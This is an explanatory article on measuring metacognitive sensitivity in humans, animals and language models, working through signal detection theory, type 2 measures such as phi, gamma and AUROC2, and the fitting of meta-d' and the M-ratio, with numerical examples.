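# Quantitative measures of metacognitive sensitivity in humans, animals and AI

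## Confidence, accuracy and signal detection theory

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. It is one part of metacognition, the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own thinking. Psychologists have asked people to rate their confidence since at least the 1880s, and researchers now also look for a relation between confidence and accuracy in animals and language models.

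In a typical experiment, a striped patch appears on a screen for a fraction of a second, tilted slightly clockwise or counterclockwise. The participant presses a key to report the tilt, then rates, from 1 (a guess) to 4 (certain), how confident they are that the report was right. This repeats for hundreds of trials.

Each trial contains two tasks. In the type 1 task, the participant makes a judgment about the world by reporting the tilt. In the type 2 task, they rate whether their type 1 answer is correct. The same distinction applies wherever answers can be right or wrong. A student recalling a word and a language model answering a quiz question are both doing type 1 tasks, and their estimates of how likely their answers are to be right are type 2 responses.

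The experiment needs many trials because a single self-assessment is nearly useless for measuring metacognitive sensitivity. If a questionnaire asks people how good their memory is, a high rating may come from someone with a good memory who knows it, or from someone with a poor memory who hasn't noticed, as Katyal and Fleming point out in *The future of metacognition research* (2024). Comparing the rating with a memory test only partly solves this problem, because a person who overestimates their memory may just tend to give high ratings. With hundreds of answers and a confidence rating for each, an experimenter can see whether confidence rises and falls with accuracy.

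### Sensitivity, bias, calibration and efficiency

A participant who gives mostly 4s when right and mostly 1s when wrong has high metacognitive sensitivity. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to give high or low confidence ratings regardless of accuracy. A simple measure of it is the average rating. If one participant uses 1 and 2 exactly where another uses 3 and 4, they differ in bias but have the same sensitivity.

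Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the proportion of answers that are correct. For example, a person or language model that reports 75% confidence on a set of questions is ideally calibrated if 75% of those answers are right (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Calibration only applies when confidence is expressed as a probability. A confidence rating of 4 means little outside the experiment, as Fleming and Lau observe in *How to measure metacognition* (2014), but anyone can compare a stated probability of 0.7 with the proportion of correct answers.

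An agent can have good sensitivity and poor calibration, or the reverse. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, stating 100% confidence whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong. Its sensitivity is perfect, because every correct answer has higher confidence than every error, and anyone who knew this pattern could pick out all 400 mistakes. But its calibration is poor, because its average confidence is 99.6% against an accuracy of 60%, and the answers given at 99% are never right. A second agent with the same 600 correct answers that states 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Fleming and Lau describe a milder, more realistic case, in which a quiz player with 60% accuracy gives 90% confidence to each correct answer and 80% to each error.

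Calibration is often easier to improve than sensitivity, because engineers can adjust a system's confidence scores after the fact. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw confidence scores into more accurate probabilities. A conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves sensitivity unchanged, because any error that scored higher than a correct answer still does. Improving an AI system's sensitivity typically requires changing its architecture or training, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025).

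Metacognitive sensitivity matters to someone deciding when to take a system's advice. For example, a person might get 70% of hard questions right alone and have an assistant that gets 80% right but is equally confident in every answer. The person's best strategy is always to follow the assistant, which gives a score of 80%. An assistant that is right only 75% of the time would be more useful if its confidence perfectly separated its correct answers from its errors. The person could follow it on the 75% and answer the rest alone, for a total of about 92%, if those remaining questions are no harder for the person than the others. Li and Steyvers derive the general conditions under which a less accurate assistant is more useful. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of moving dot was most common, and advice with higher metacognitive sensitivity led to better decisions.

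Metacognitive efficiency is metacognitive sensitivity relative to the level that type 1 performance makes possible. The measure is needed because the same person will usually show higher sensitivity on an easy task than on a hard one. For example, a participant who sees nothing and presses one of two keys at random will be right half the time, but has no information that could distinguish the correct trials from the errors. Sensitivity must then be zero, however good the person is at self-assessment. Working out how much sensitivity is possible when performance is above chance requires a model of the type 1 decision.

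### Two distributions and a criterion

The usual model is signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noisy evidence that dates from the 1950s. It is valuable to psychology because it separates how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to give one answer rather than the other. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how radiologists in 1949 were puzzled to find that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the explanation was that some demanded more evidence than others before calling an image positive.

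In the model, each patch produces a single number inside the observer, the evidence x, with higher values favouring "clockwise". Noise in the display and in the nervous system makes x vary from trial to trial, even for the same patch. Over many trials, the values for counterclockwise patches form a normal distribution (a bell curve), and those for clockwise patches form another with a higher mean. In the equal-variance version, both curves have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The distance between their means is d', the type 1 sensitivity. With zero at the point where the curves cross, the means are −d'/2 and +d'/2.

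The observer chooses which key to press by comparing x with a cut-off, the criterion c. The observer answers "clockwise" if x is above c and "counterclockwise" otherwise. Because the curves overlap, some answers will be wrong wherever the cut-off lies.

By convention, one stimulus counts as the signal. *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, which used a tilt task of this kind, treated clockwise targets as the signal. Calling a clockwise patch clockwise is then a hit, and calling it counterclockwise is a miss. Calling a counterclockwise patch clockwise is a false alarm, and calling it counterclockwise is a correct rejection. The hit rate (HR) is the share of clockwise patches that the observer calls clockwise, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of counterclockwise patches that the observer calls clockwise.

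These two rates are enough to recover both d' and c. The hit rate is the area under the right-hand curve that lies beyond c, and the false-alarm rate is the area under the left-hand curve beyond the same point. The function z converts an area back into a distance in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applied to the two rates, it gives z(HR) = d'/2 − c and z(FAR) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other removes c, and adding them removes d':

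d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −0.5 × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

An observer with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has z-scores of about 0.5 and −0.5, so d' is about 1 and c is 0. With 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the z-scores are about 1 and −1, so d' is about 2 and c is again 0. A d' of 0 means the observer cannot tell the stimuli apart.

Both of these observers are unbiased. Stanislaw and Todorov give an example of a biased observer, who has 93.3% hits and 30.9% false alarms. The z-scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2, the same as for the observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms. But c is −0.5, which indicates a bias towards answering "yes, signal". If both stimuli are equally common, the biased observer gets 81% of trials right and the unbiased observer with the same d' gets 84%. Percentage correct therefore mixes discrimination with response bias, which d' and c measure separately.

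Observers often have good reason to favor one response. For an airport baggage screener, missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless suitcase, which is a reason to set a low criterion, but bombs are rare, which is a reason to set a high one. Landy reports in *Signal Detection Theory* that people move their criterion in the right direction when rewards or frequencies change, though typically not far enough.

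In one of Landy's examples, an observer scores 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 trials without a signal, which gives a d' of 1.17 and, by the formula above, a c of about −0.20. Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the left-hand curve instead, and so reports 0.385. If the observer had no false alarms, the z of the false-alarm rate would be infinite, so analysts commonly add half a trial to each cell of the results.

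Separating d' from c also requires the evidence to follow two normal distributions with equal variance. Otherwise, the estimate of d' shifts when the observer changes only the criterion. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to detect this problem. Fleming and Lau regard equal variance as a more or less acceptable assumption for the type 1 decision, especially in tasks with two alternatives.

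### Confidence as distance from the criterion

The model has a natural place for confidence. If x falls close to the criterion, the patch could easily have been of either kind. If x falls far out to one side, one answer is much more likely than the other. For an observer with c = 0 who sees both stimuli equally often, the chance that the answer is correct is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d' × |x|))

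where |x| is the distance from the criterion. With a d' of 2, evidence at a distance of 0.1 means a 55% chance of being right, a distance of 1 means 88%, and a distance of 2 means 98%. So an observer who is more confident the further x lies from the criterion is following a sensible rule.

To turn distance into a rating, the observer needs more cut-offs. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, place them on both sides of c. With two confidence levels, low and high, there is one cut-off to the left of c for "counterclockwise" answers and one to the right for "clockwise" answers. The observer reports high confidence when the evidence falls outside these two cut-offs and low confidence when it falls between them. A scale from 1 to 4 needs three cut-offs on each side, or seven in all including c.

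In this model, metacognitive bias is reflected in where an observer places the outer cut-offs. An observer who moves these cut-offs closer to c reports high confidence more often, even with the same evidence.

### Hits and false alarms of the second kind

In the type 2 task, the observer has to tell their own correct answers from their own errors. The same vocabulary therefore applies, with high confidence counting as "yes". The table shows the four outcomes and their expected counts over 1,000 trials for an observer with d' = 2, c = 0 and confidence cut-offs at −1 and +1.

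| Type 1 answer | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Type 2 hit: 500 | Type 2 miss: 341 |
| Incorrect | Type 2 false alarm: 23 | Type 2 correct rejection: 136 |

Type 2 terms are easy to confuse with their type 1 counterparts. A type 2 hit is any correct answer given with high confidence, including a type 1 correct rejection, and a type 2 correct rejection is an error made with low confidence.

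The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct answers given with high confidence, here 500 of 841, or 0.59. The type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of errors made with high confidence, here 23 of 159, or 0.14. Both match Maniscalco and Lau's figures for this observer. The difference between the two rates indicates metacognitive sensitivity, because they would be equal if the observer's confidence ratings were unrelated to accuracy.

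However, both rates depend on where the observer sets the confidence cut-offs. If the observer moves them in to −0.5 and +0.5, the type 2 hit rate rises to 0.82 and the false-alarm rate to 0.42, although the evidence and the type 1 answers are unchanged. The same problem arose with the radiologists. One remedy is AUROC2, which is the area under the curve traced by plotting the two rates at every possible cut-off.

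Measured type 2 performance also depends on where the observer puts the confidence cut-offs on the two sides. Maniscalco and Lau move them to −1.5 and 0.76, which makes the observer strict about confidence in one answer and lenient about the other. The overall type 2 false-alarm rate stays at 0.14 while the hit rate drops from 0.59 to 0.54, so the observer looks slightly worse at the type 2 task only because its standard for confidence differs between the two answers.

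Type 1 performance has a larger effect. If the cut-offs return to −1 and +1 and a harder task lowers d' from 2 to 1, the type 2 hit rate becomes 0.45 and the false-alarm rate 0.22, a much smaller gap. At a d' of 0, both rates are 0.32. Yet the observer makes full use of the evidence when rating confidence in all three cases, so efficiency has not changed. Meta-d' is meant to allow for the effect of type 1 performance, and it expresses the sensitivity of confidence in the same units as d'.

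These measures all describe a statistical relation between ratings and correctness, which many different processes could produce. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) describes how people base their confidence on a range of cues, some more helpful than others, such as how easily related information comes to mind or how long the answer took. A participant who gave a 4 after every quick response and a 1 after every slow one would show metacognitive sensitivity on any task where quick responses are more often right, even if they never considered the strength of the evidence. Whether the participant consciously saw the patch is a separate question. Low scores are just as hard to trace to a cause. Metacognitive efficiency falls when confidence cut-offs vary from trial to trial and when extra noise enters the evidence behind the rating, and Fleming and Lau note that meta-d' cannot distinguish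 between these two causes.

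## Direct comparisons of confidence with accuracy

The simplest measures of metacognitive sensitivity use only whether each answer was correct and how confident the participant was in it. Most of them assume nothing about how the participant reached the answer, so they work equally well for a tilt judgment, a memory test or a quiz. With two confidence levels, each trial has one of the four type 2 outcomes. For example, the observer with a d' of 2 and confidence cut-offs at −1 and +1 had 500 type 2 hits, 341 misses, 23 false alarms and 136 correct rejections. The measures differ in how they turn these counts into a single number.

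### Correlations and differences in means

Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation between accuracy and confidence. The experimenter codes each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, codes its confidence as 1 if high and 0 if low, and correlates the two lists. If H2 is the type 2 hit rate, F2 the type 2 false-alarm rate, p the share of answers that are correct and q the share given with high confidence, then

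phi = (H2 − F2) × √[p(1 − p) / q(1 − q)]

For this observer, phi is 0.33. It would be 1 if every correct answer had high confidence and every error low confidence, and 0 if confidence and accuracy were unrelated. With more than two confidence levels, the experimenter correlates accuracy with the ratings themselves, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

Because q is in the formula, phi changes with metacognitive bias. If the observer becomes stricter and moves the cut-offs to −2 and +2, phi falls to 0.18, although the evidence is the same. *How to measure metacognition* describes an extreme case, a participant who is too modest to rate any answer above "low". Confidence then never varies, so phi is undefined, however well the participant can recognise their mistakes.

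Another measure subtracts the average confidence on errors from the average confidence on correct answers. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) calls this difference ΔConf. If confidence is coded as 0 or 1, ΔConf equals H2 − F2, which is 0.45 for the observer above. Adding the same amount to every rating leaves ΔConf unchanged, but stretching the ratings over more of the scale increases it. For example, the agent that states 100% when right and 99% when wrong and the quiz player who states 90% and 80% both separate their correct answers from their errors perfectly, but ΔConf is one percentage point for the agent and ten for the quiz player.

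Goodman and Kruskal's gamma avoids this problem by using only the order of the ratings. It compares every correct answer with every error. A pair is concordant if the correct answer has the higher confidence, discordant if the error does, and tied if the two ratings are equal. Then

gamma = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

The observer's 841 correct answers and 159 errors form 133,719 pairs. Of these, 500 × 136 = 68,000 are concordant and 341 × 23 = 7,843 are discordant, so gamma is 0.79. The other 57,876 pairs (43%) are ties, which gamma excludes.

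Gamma can be misleading because it ignores ties. Suppose an observer reports high confidence only once in 1,000 trials, on an answer that happens to be correct. No pair is discordant, so gamma is 1, its maximum, although the ratings do not help find errors among the other 999 answers. A less extreme shift towards strictness has a similar effect, as moving the cut-offs from ±1 to ±2 raises gamma from 0.79 to 0.93, while phi falls.

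Gamma was nevertheless the standard measure in memory research for decades. Thomas Nelson recommended it in 1984, partly because it does not require the evidence to be normally distributed. According to *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013), Masson and Rotello later found that half of 64 articles on metacognition published in selected journals from 2000 to 2008 had followed Nelson's advice. Masson and Rotello's simulations showed that gamma shifts with a person's tendency to use high or low ratings. Two groups can therefore differ in gamma because one is more cautious, even if both are equally good at recognizing their errors.

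### The type 2 ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the rates of hits and false alarms change as a cut-off moves. For the type 2 version, the experimenter splits a confidence scale from 1 to 4 into low and high in three ways, and calculates H2 and F2 for each. The first and most lenient split counts only 1 as low, the second counts 1 and 2, and the third counts 1, 2 and 3. Each split gives one point on a graph with F2 on the horizontal axis and H2 on the vertical axis. The points, joined to each other and to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), form the type 2 ROC.

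For an observer with a d' of 2 and cut-offs at ±0.5, ±1 and ±2, the three points are (0.42, 0.82), (0.14, 0.59) and (0.01, 0.19). AUROC2, the area under the lines that join them, is 0.78. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the points would lie on the diagonal and the area would be 0.5. The area would be 1 if confidence perfectly separated correct responses from errors.

AUROC2 can also be calculated from the same pairs as gamma:

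AUROC2 = (concordant + ½ × tied) / all pairs

Gamma and AUROC2 therefore differ only in how they treat ties. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC2 − 1. The observer with one high-confidence answer in 1,000 has a gamma of 1 but an AUROC2 barely above 0.5, which much better reflects how informative the ratings are.

With only two confidence levels the curve has a single point between the corners, and the area reduces to

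AUROC2 = (1 + H2 − F2) / 2

*How to measure metacognition* recommends AUROC2 over phi and gamma because it is in theory free of metacognitive bias. This holds for the complete curve, because a cut-off only selects a point on it, but less so for a curve drawn from one or two points. For the observer with a d' of 2, the one-point area is 0.73 with cut-offs at ±1 but 0.59 at ±2, where most pairs are ties. A continuous scale would give 0.80 in both cases. A participant who uses only two of the four available ratings can therefore score lower than one with the same evidence who uses all four.

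AUROC2 also depends on the type 1 criterion, as Galvin and colleagues showed mathematically in 2003. Barrett and colleagues compare two ideal observers that detect a stimulus with a d' of 1. One is unbiased, and the other requires so much evidence that it almost always answers "absent". The second observer has the higher type 2 curve. It is right on nearly every trial without a stimulus and wrong on nearly every trial with one, so recognizing its errors amounts to telling the two kinds of trial apart. On a continuous confidence scale, the area under the curve rises from about 0.66 to about 0.76, although the evidence is the same.

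### Type 2 d' and a'

Several researchers applied the formula for d' to the type 2 rates:

type 2 d' = z(H2) − z(F2)

Researchers hoped that type 2 d' would stay the same when a participant became more or less willing to report high confidence. *Confidence and Accuracy of Near-Threshold Discrimination Responses* (Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler, 2001) used a version called a' in four experiments on subliminal perception to measure whether participants were aware of the stimuli.

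The formula only removes bias if the evidence is normally distributed on both correct and error trials, with equal variance. Galvin and colleagues showed that this is impossible if the type 1 evidence is normal with equal variance. For an unbiased observer with a d' of 2, distances from the criterion on correct trials follow a normal curve centred at 1 but cut off below zero, because evidence on that side of the criterion produces an error. On error trials, the distances follow only the tail that crossed the criterion, which is highest at zero and falls away from there. The standard deviations are 0.79 for correct trials and 0.45 for errors. Barrett and colleagues point out that no rescaling of the evidence axis turns this pair into two normal curves.

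They also calculated how much this matters by varying the criterion and cut-offs of an ideal observer with a d' of 1. With an unbiased criterion and confidence cut-offs 0.1 to either side of it, type 2 d' is 0.40. With a strict criterion and less symmetrical cut-offs, it is 0.95. Both cases are plausible, since all the hit and false-alarm rates lie between 5% and 95%. When the criterion is unbiased, type 2 d' is highest if the observer almost never reports high confidence. More extreme cut-offs can make type 2 d' negative or larger than d' itself.

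In 2007, Evans and Azzopardi found the same weakness in a', which varied strongly with response bias in both simulations and experiments. Rahnev left a' out of a comparison of 17 measures because a' is based on incorrect assumptions about the distributions.

### Two ideal observers

Type 1 performance affects all of these measures and the type 2 rates used to calculate them, and no choice of cut-offs removes the effect. Suppose two observers do a tilt task. One sees faint patches and has a d' of 1, and the other sees clearer patches and has a d' of 2. Both have a criterion of 0 and report high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1 unit from that criterion.

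Let Φ(a) be the area under a standard normal curve below a, so that Φ is the reverse of z. Since the two kinds of patch mirror each other, it is enough to consider clockwise patches, for which the evidence has a mean of d'/2. The observer is correct when the evidence is above 0, which happens with probability Φ(d'/2), and correct with high confidence when it is above 1, which happens with probability Φ(d'/2 − 1). Errors are the trials with evidence below 0, and high-confidence errors are those with evidence below −1. Dividing gives

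H2 = Φ(d'/2 − 1) / Φ(d'/2)

F2 = Φ(−d'/2 − 1) / Φ(−d'/2)

For the observer with a d' of 1, H2 = 0.309 / 0.691 = 0.45 and F2 = 0.067 / 0.309 = 0.22. For the observer with a d' of 2, H2 = 0.500 / 0.841 = 0.59 and F2 = 0.023 / 0.159 = 0.14. The one-point AUROC2 is therefore (1 + 0.45 − 0.22) / 2, or about 0.61, for the first observer and about 0.73 for the second. Barrett and colleagues give formulas that also cover biased criteria and unequal variances.

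The second observer appears much better at recognizing its errors, but both observers make full use of their evidence, so the difference comes entirely from the type 1 task.

The reason is that an answer based on evidence at a given distance from the criterion is less likely to be correct on a harder task. When the evidence is one unit from the criterion, the answer has an 88% chance of being correct if d' is 2, but only a 73% chance if d' is 1.

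The table gives each measure for both observers, and for the second observer with more lenient and stricter cut-offs. The difference in mean confidence is based on confidence ratings of 0 and 1.

| Measure | d' = 1, cut-offs ±1 | d' = 2, cut-offs ±1 | d' = 2, cut-offs ±0.5 | d' = 2, cut-offs ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Gamma | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Difference in mean confidence | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
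| Type 2 d' | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| AUROC2, two levels | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| AUROC2, continuous scale | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a continuous confidence scale, AUROC2 no longer depends on the cut-offs, but the gap between the observers remains. Gamma does not remove this gap either, although Nelson wanted a measure of metacognition with no built-in relation to performance on the memory test.

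The same raw score can therefore mean opposite things, depending on d'. An AUROC2 of 0.70 is below what an unbiased observer with a d' of 2 could achieve, so the confidence ratings don't use all the available evidence. For an unbiased observer with a d' of 1, the same score is higher than the type 1 evidence allows, so the ratings must draw on additional information, such as evidence that arrived after the answer.

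This makes raw comparisons between tasks, species or AI models hard to interpret. If people have a higher AUROC2 for vision than for memory, the visual task may just have been easier. A monkey may score lower than a person because it finds the type 1 discrimination harder. If one language model has a higher AUROC2 than another on the same questions, the cause may be better self-monitoring or stronger evidence about the answers. The size of the effect depends on how well the two-distribution model describes each case, but a difference in raw scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

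### Holding accuracy constant

One early solution was to make the type 1 task equally hard for everyone. Fleming and colleagues did this in a 2010 study, which *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) describes and reanalyses. Participants saw two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one display had a higher contrast than the rest. Participants said which display contained it and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

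The experiment used a staircase, a procedure that adjusts the difficulty based on the participant's answers. Two correct answers in a row lowered the contrast of the odd patch by one step, and an error raised it by one step. The contrast settles where steps down and steps up are equally likely, so the chance of two correct answers in a row is one half, and the chance of a single correct answer is √0.5, or about 71%. Participants with sharper vision saw fainter patches but had roughly the same accuracy as the others. AUROC2 still varied across participants and was uncorrelated with their type 1 performance.

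However, a staircase mixes easier and harder trials, which inflates AUROC2. Rahnev and Fleming give an extreme example in which half the patches are invisible and half are obvious. A participant gets 50% of the invisible ones right and 100% of the obvious ones, or 75% overall. If they report high confidence whenever they can see the patch, two thirds of their correct answers have high confidence and none of their errors do, which gives an AUROC2 of 0.83. An unbiased observer who gets 75% right at a single intermediate contrast has a d' of about 1.35, and cannot score above about 0.71 even with a continuous confidence scale. Katyal and Fleming note that difficulty itself becomes a cue to confidence when it varies. The participant can then score well by noticing which trials are hard, without detecting whether their own processing went wrong on a particular trial.

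Real staircases produce a milder mixture, with many trials near the middle and few at the extremes. To test whether this mixture inflates scores, Rahnev and Fleming took the data from 31 participants in the 2010 study and compared each person's score across all 500 trials with their score at the contrast they had seen most often, about 122 trials on average. Type 1 d' did not differ significantly between the two sets, but AUROC2 was 0.034 higher and phi 0.047 higher across all trials. Scores from three neighbouring contrasts fell in between. The result held when random sampling equalized the number of trials, and participants who had experienced more variable contrasts showed more inflation.

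An increase of 0.034 matters on a measure that normally runs from 0.5 to 1. It could create a false difference between two groups with identical accuracy if one had a more variable staircase. Rahnev and Fleming argue that lapses in alertness and gradual improvement with practice probably inflate scores in the same way, because they make some trials harder than others. Using a single fixed difficulty avoids the staircase's mix of difficulties, but accuracy can again differ between people, so the scores need a statistical correction such as meta-d'.

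Quizzes and memory tests have a similar problem even without a staircase, because their items vary in difficulty. Two sets of questions that produce the same accuracy can give different AUROC2 scores if one contains mostly medium questions and the other mixes very easy and very hard ones.

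## How meta-d' and the M-ratio are computed

Meta-d' expresses the quality of a person's confidence ratings as a d' value, which an experimenter can compare directly with the d' of the person's answers. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) introduced it in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, and their 2014 chapter gives the full mathematics.

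A third observer in the tilt task has a d' of 2, like the second observer, but its type 2 hit and false-alarm rates are 0.45 and 0.22 instead of 0.59 and 0.14. The first observer, an ideal observer with a d' of 1, has the same type 2 rates as the third, so the third observer's meta-d' is 1, half of its d'. An ideal observer here bases its answer and its confidence on the same evidence and adds no noise in between.

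That comparison was easy because the numbers were chosen to match. With real data, a computer has to search for the ideal observer that best reproduces the ratings.

### From counts to meta-d'

The experimenter first counts how often the participant gave each rating, separately for each combination of stimulus and answer. With 500 patches of each kind and two confidence levels, the third observer's expected counts are:

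| Patch | "Counterclockwise", high | "Counterclockwise", low | "Clockwise", low | "Clockwise", high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterclockwise | 188 | 233 | 62 | 17 |
| Clockwise | 17 | 62 | 233 | 188 |

The next step uses only the answers, not the ratings. The observer answered "clockwise" for 421 of the 500 clockwise patches and 79 of the 500 counterclockwise ones, so the hit rate is 0.84 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16. The usual formulas give a d' of 2 and a c of 0.

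The experimenter then posits an ideal observer whose sensitivity, meta-d', is unknown. This ideal observer also needs a criterion. Simply copying the participant's c would cause trouble, because the same c can be moderate when the two curves are far apart and extreme when they are close together. Maniscalco and Lau instead keep the relative criterion, c' = c / d', the same for both observers:

meta-c = meta-d' × c / d'

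In one of their examples, a participant has a d' of 3 and a c of 1, which puts the criterion two thirds of the way from the midpoint to the mean of the right-hand curve. For an ideal observer with a d' of 1, that mean is at 0.5, so the same relative criterion is at 0.33. A criterion left at 1 would be well beyond the mean.

Next come the type 2 rates that the ideal observer would show. Write m for meta-d', a for the confidence cut-off on the left and b for the one on the right. As before, Φ gives the area under a standard normal curve below a point. For "clockwise" answers, the rates are

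H2 = Φ(m/2 − b) / Φ(m/2 − meta-c)

F2 = Φ(−m/2 − b) / Φ(−m/2 − meta-c)

and for "counterclockwise" answers they are

H2 = Φ(m/2 + a) / Φ(m/2 + meta-c)

F2 = Φ(−m/2 + a) / Φ(−m/2 + meta-c)

These formulas extend those for the first two observers to uneven cut-offs and criteria other than 0. With m = 1, b = 1 and meta-c = 0, the first two of these formulas give 0.45 and 0.22, which are the third observer's rates.

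The method calculates type 2 rates separately for each answer because, as Barrett and colleagues note, many different values of meta-d' could produce the same overall rates. Separating them also stops uneven cut-offs from lowering the score. For the earlier observer with a d' of 2 and cut-offs at −1.5 and 0.76, the rates are 0.37 and 0.04 for one answer and 0.71 and 0.25 for the other. An ideal observer with a d' of 2 would produce both pairs, so meta-d' is 2. Maniscalco and Lau leave open whether having a different standard for each answer is itself a metacognitive failing, and offer separate code for researchers who want to count it as one.

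### Choosing the best fit

With two confidence levels, the experimenter has four observed rates and three unknowns (meta-d' and the two cut-offs). A four-point scale gives 12 rates and seven unknowns. An exact solution rarely exists, so researchers use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the values that make the observed ratings most probable.

For any candidate values, the model gives the probability P of each rating y after stimulus s and answer r. This is the area between the two cut-offs that bound the rating, divided by the area on that side of the criterion. If the participant gave that rating n times, the likelihood is the product over all combinations,

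L = ∏ P(y | s, r)^n(y, s, r)

In practice the computer maximises the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log L = Σ n(y, s, r) × log P(y | s, r)

Because the third observer's data are symmetrical, this reduces to

log L = 376 log H2 + 466 log(1 − H2) + 34 log F2 + 124 log(1 − F2)

The table shows four candidate values of meta-d', each with its best cut-offs. The last column compares each candidate's likelihood with that of the best candidate.

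| meta-d' | Best cut-offs | Predicted H2 | Predicted F2 | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.91 | 0.43 | 0.31 | about 1/60 |
| 1 | ±1.00 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1.5 | ±1.11 | 0.46 | 0.14 | about 1/50 |
| 2 | ±1.23 | 0.49 | 0.08 | about 1/10,000,000 |

A meta-d' of 2 would require far fewer high-confidence errors than the observer made. But by the usual statistical rule, these 1,000 trials are compatible with any meta-d' from about 0.65 to 1.35.

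Maniscalco's *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* provides free code for fitting meta-d' by maximum likelihood or by a cruder, slower method that minimises the squared differences between observed and predicted rates. Barrett and colleagues solve the equations for each answer separately, then average the two values of meta-d', weighted by how often the participant gave each answer. They found that this gave similar results to the squared-error method in most of the cases they examined.

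### The M-ratio and M-diff

There are two common ways to compare meta-d' with d':

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

M-diff = meta-d' − d'

The first two observers have an M-ratio of 1 and an M-diff of 0. The third has an M-ratio of 0.5 and an M-diff of −1. The two measures can rank people differently. Someone with a d' of 3 and a meta-d' of 2 has the same M-diff as the third observer, but a higher M-ratio of 0.67.

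Meta-d' is still useful by itself. Maniscalco and Lau distinguish absolute from relative type 2 sensitivity. The first and third observers both have a meta-d' of 1, so in absolute terms they are equally good at telling their correct answers from their errors. In relative terms the first is better, because it reaches that level with weaker evidence. An employer deciding whose confidence to rely on may care about absolute sensitivity, while a psychologist comparing self-monitoring in two groups with different accuracy needs the relative measure.

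An M-ratio of 0.5 means that the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with half the d'. If an observer averages independent samples of evidence, d' grows with the square root of the number of samples, so halving d' corresponds to losing three quarters of the samples, not half.

The ratio also does not measure the quality of the evidence behind the ratings. Maniscalco and Lau simulated 10 million trials from an observer with a d' of 2 that rated its confidence from a noisy copy of the evidence. The added noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise already present. An observer that judged the tilt from the noisy copy would have a d' of 2/√2, or 1.41, but the fitted meta-d' was 1.07. Rating confidence is harder than making the original judgment because the ratings must separate correct answers from errors among trials where the evidence already favoured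 the same answer.

Different processes can also produce the same score. Suppose an observer with a d' of 2 uses the ideal rule, with cut-offs at ±1, on 51% of trials. On the rest it rates at random, giving high confidence 29% of the time, so those ratings carry no information about its accuracy. Its type 2 rates are 0.45 and 0.22, the same as the third observer's, and its M-ratio is also 0.5. Maniscalco and Lau therefore describe meta-d' as "descriptive but not explanatory".

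In the 2012 experiment, participants did a two-interval forced-choice visual task, in which a target appears in one of two intervals and the participant says which. Maniscalco and Lau found that meta-d' was close to d' but significantly below it. People's ratings thus used most, but not all, of the information available to them according to the model.

### Separate scores for each answer

Some tasks, such as detection, have two answers that differ in kind. When participants report whether a faint patch was present or absent, their confidence may distinguish correct from incorrect responses better for one answer than for the other. To compute response-specific meta-d', researchers apply the same fitting procedure to each answer separately, with the same relative criterion for both.

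Maniscalco and Lau tested separate meta-d' fits for each answer on a simulated observer with a d' of 2. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 to the observer's confidence after one answer and no noise after the other. Meta-d' was 0.78 for the answer with noise and 2.00 for the answer without it, a difference that a single overall meta-d' would have hidden.

However, the same pattern can arise without any difference in metacognition. The standard method assumes that the two evidence curves are equally wide, which is often doubtful in detection tasks. Maniscalco and Lau simulated a second observer with one curve about 1.4 times as wide as the other. Its confidence used the same evidence as its answers, with no added noise. Fitting the equal-variance model to its data gave response-specific values of 1.05 and 2.40. The overall meta-d' was 1.47 against a d' of 1.7, an M-ratio of 0.86.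 The observer therefore appeared inefficient, although its confidence ratings had lost no information, and it seemed to have much better insight into one answer than the other.

Unequal variance in the type 1 evidence and unequal noise in confidence can each be mistaken for the other. An unequal-variance model fitted to the first observer reproduced the data fairly well by making one curve wider, although the observer's curves were equally wide and only the noise in confidence differed. So if people seem worse at recognising their mistakes after "absent" answers, the cause may lie in the type 1 evidence.

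Researchers cannot solve this by estimating the widths from the confidence ratings, because those ratings are what they are trying to assess. Maniscalco once distributed code that did this by default, but now recommends assuming equal widths unless there is an independent estimate. Experimenters can get one by varying how often each stimulus appears, or the rewards for each answer, and measuring how the hit and false-alarm rates change. Alternatively, they can use a two-interval design, in which each trial contains both stimuli and only their order varies, so the evidence should vary equally for both orders.

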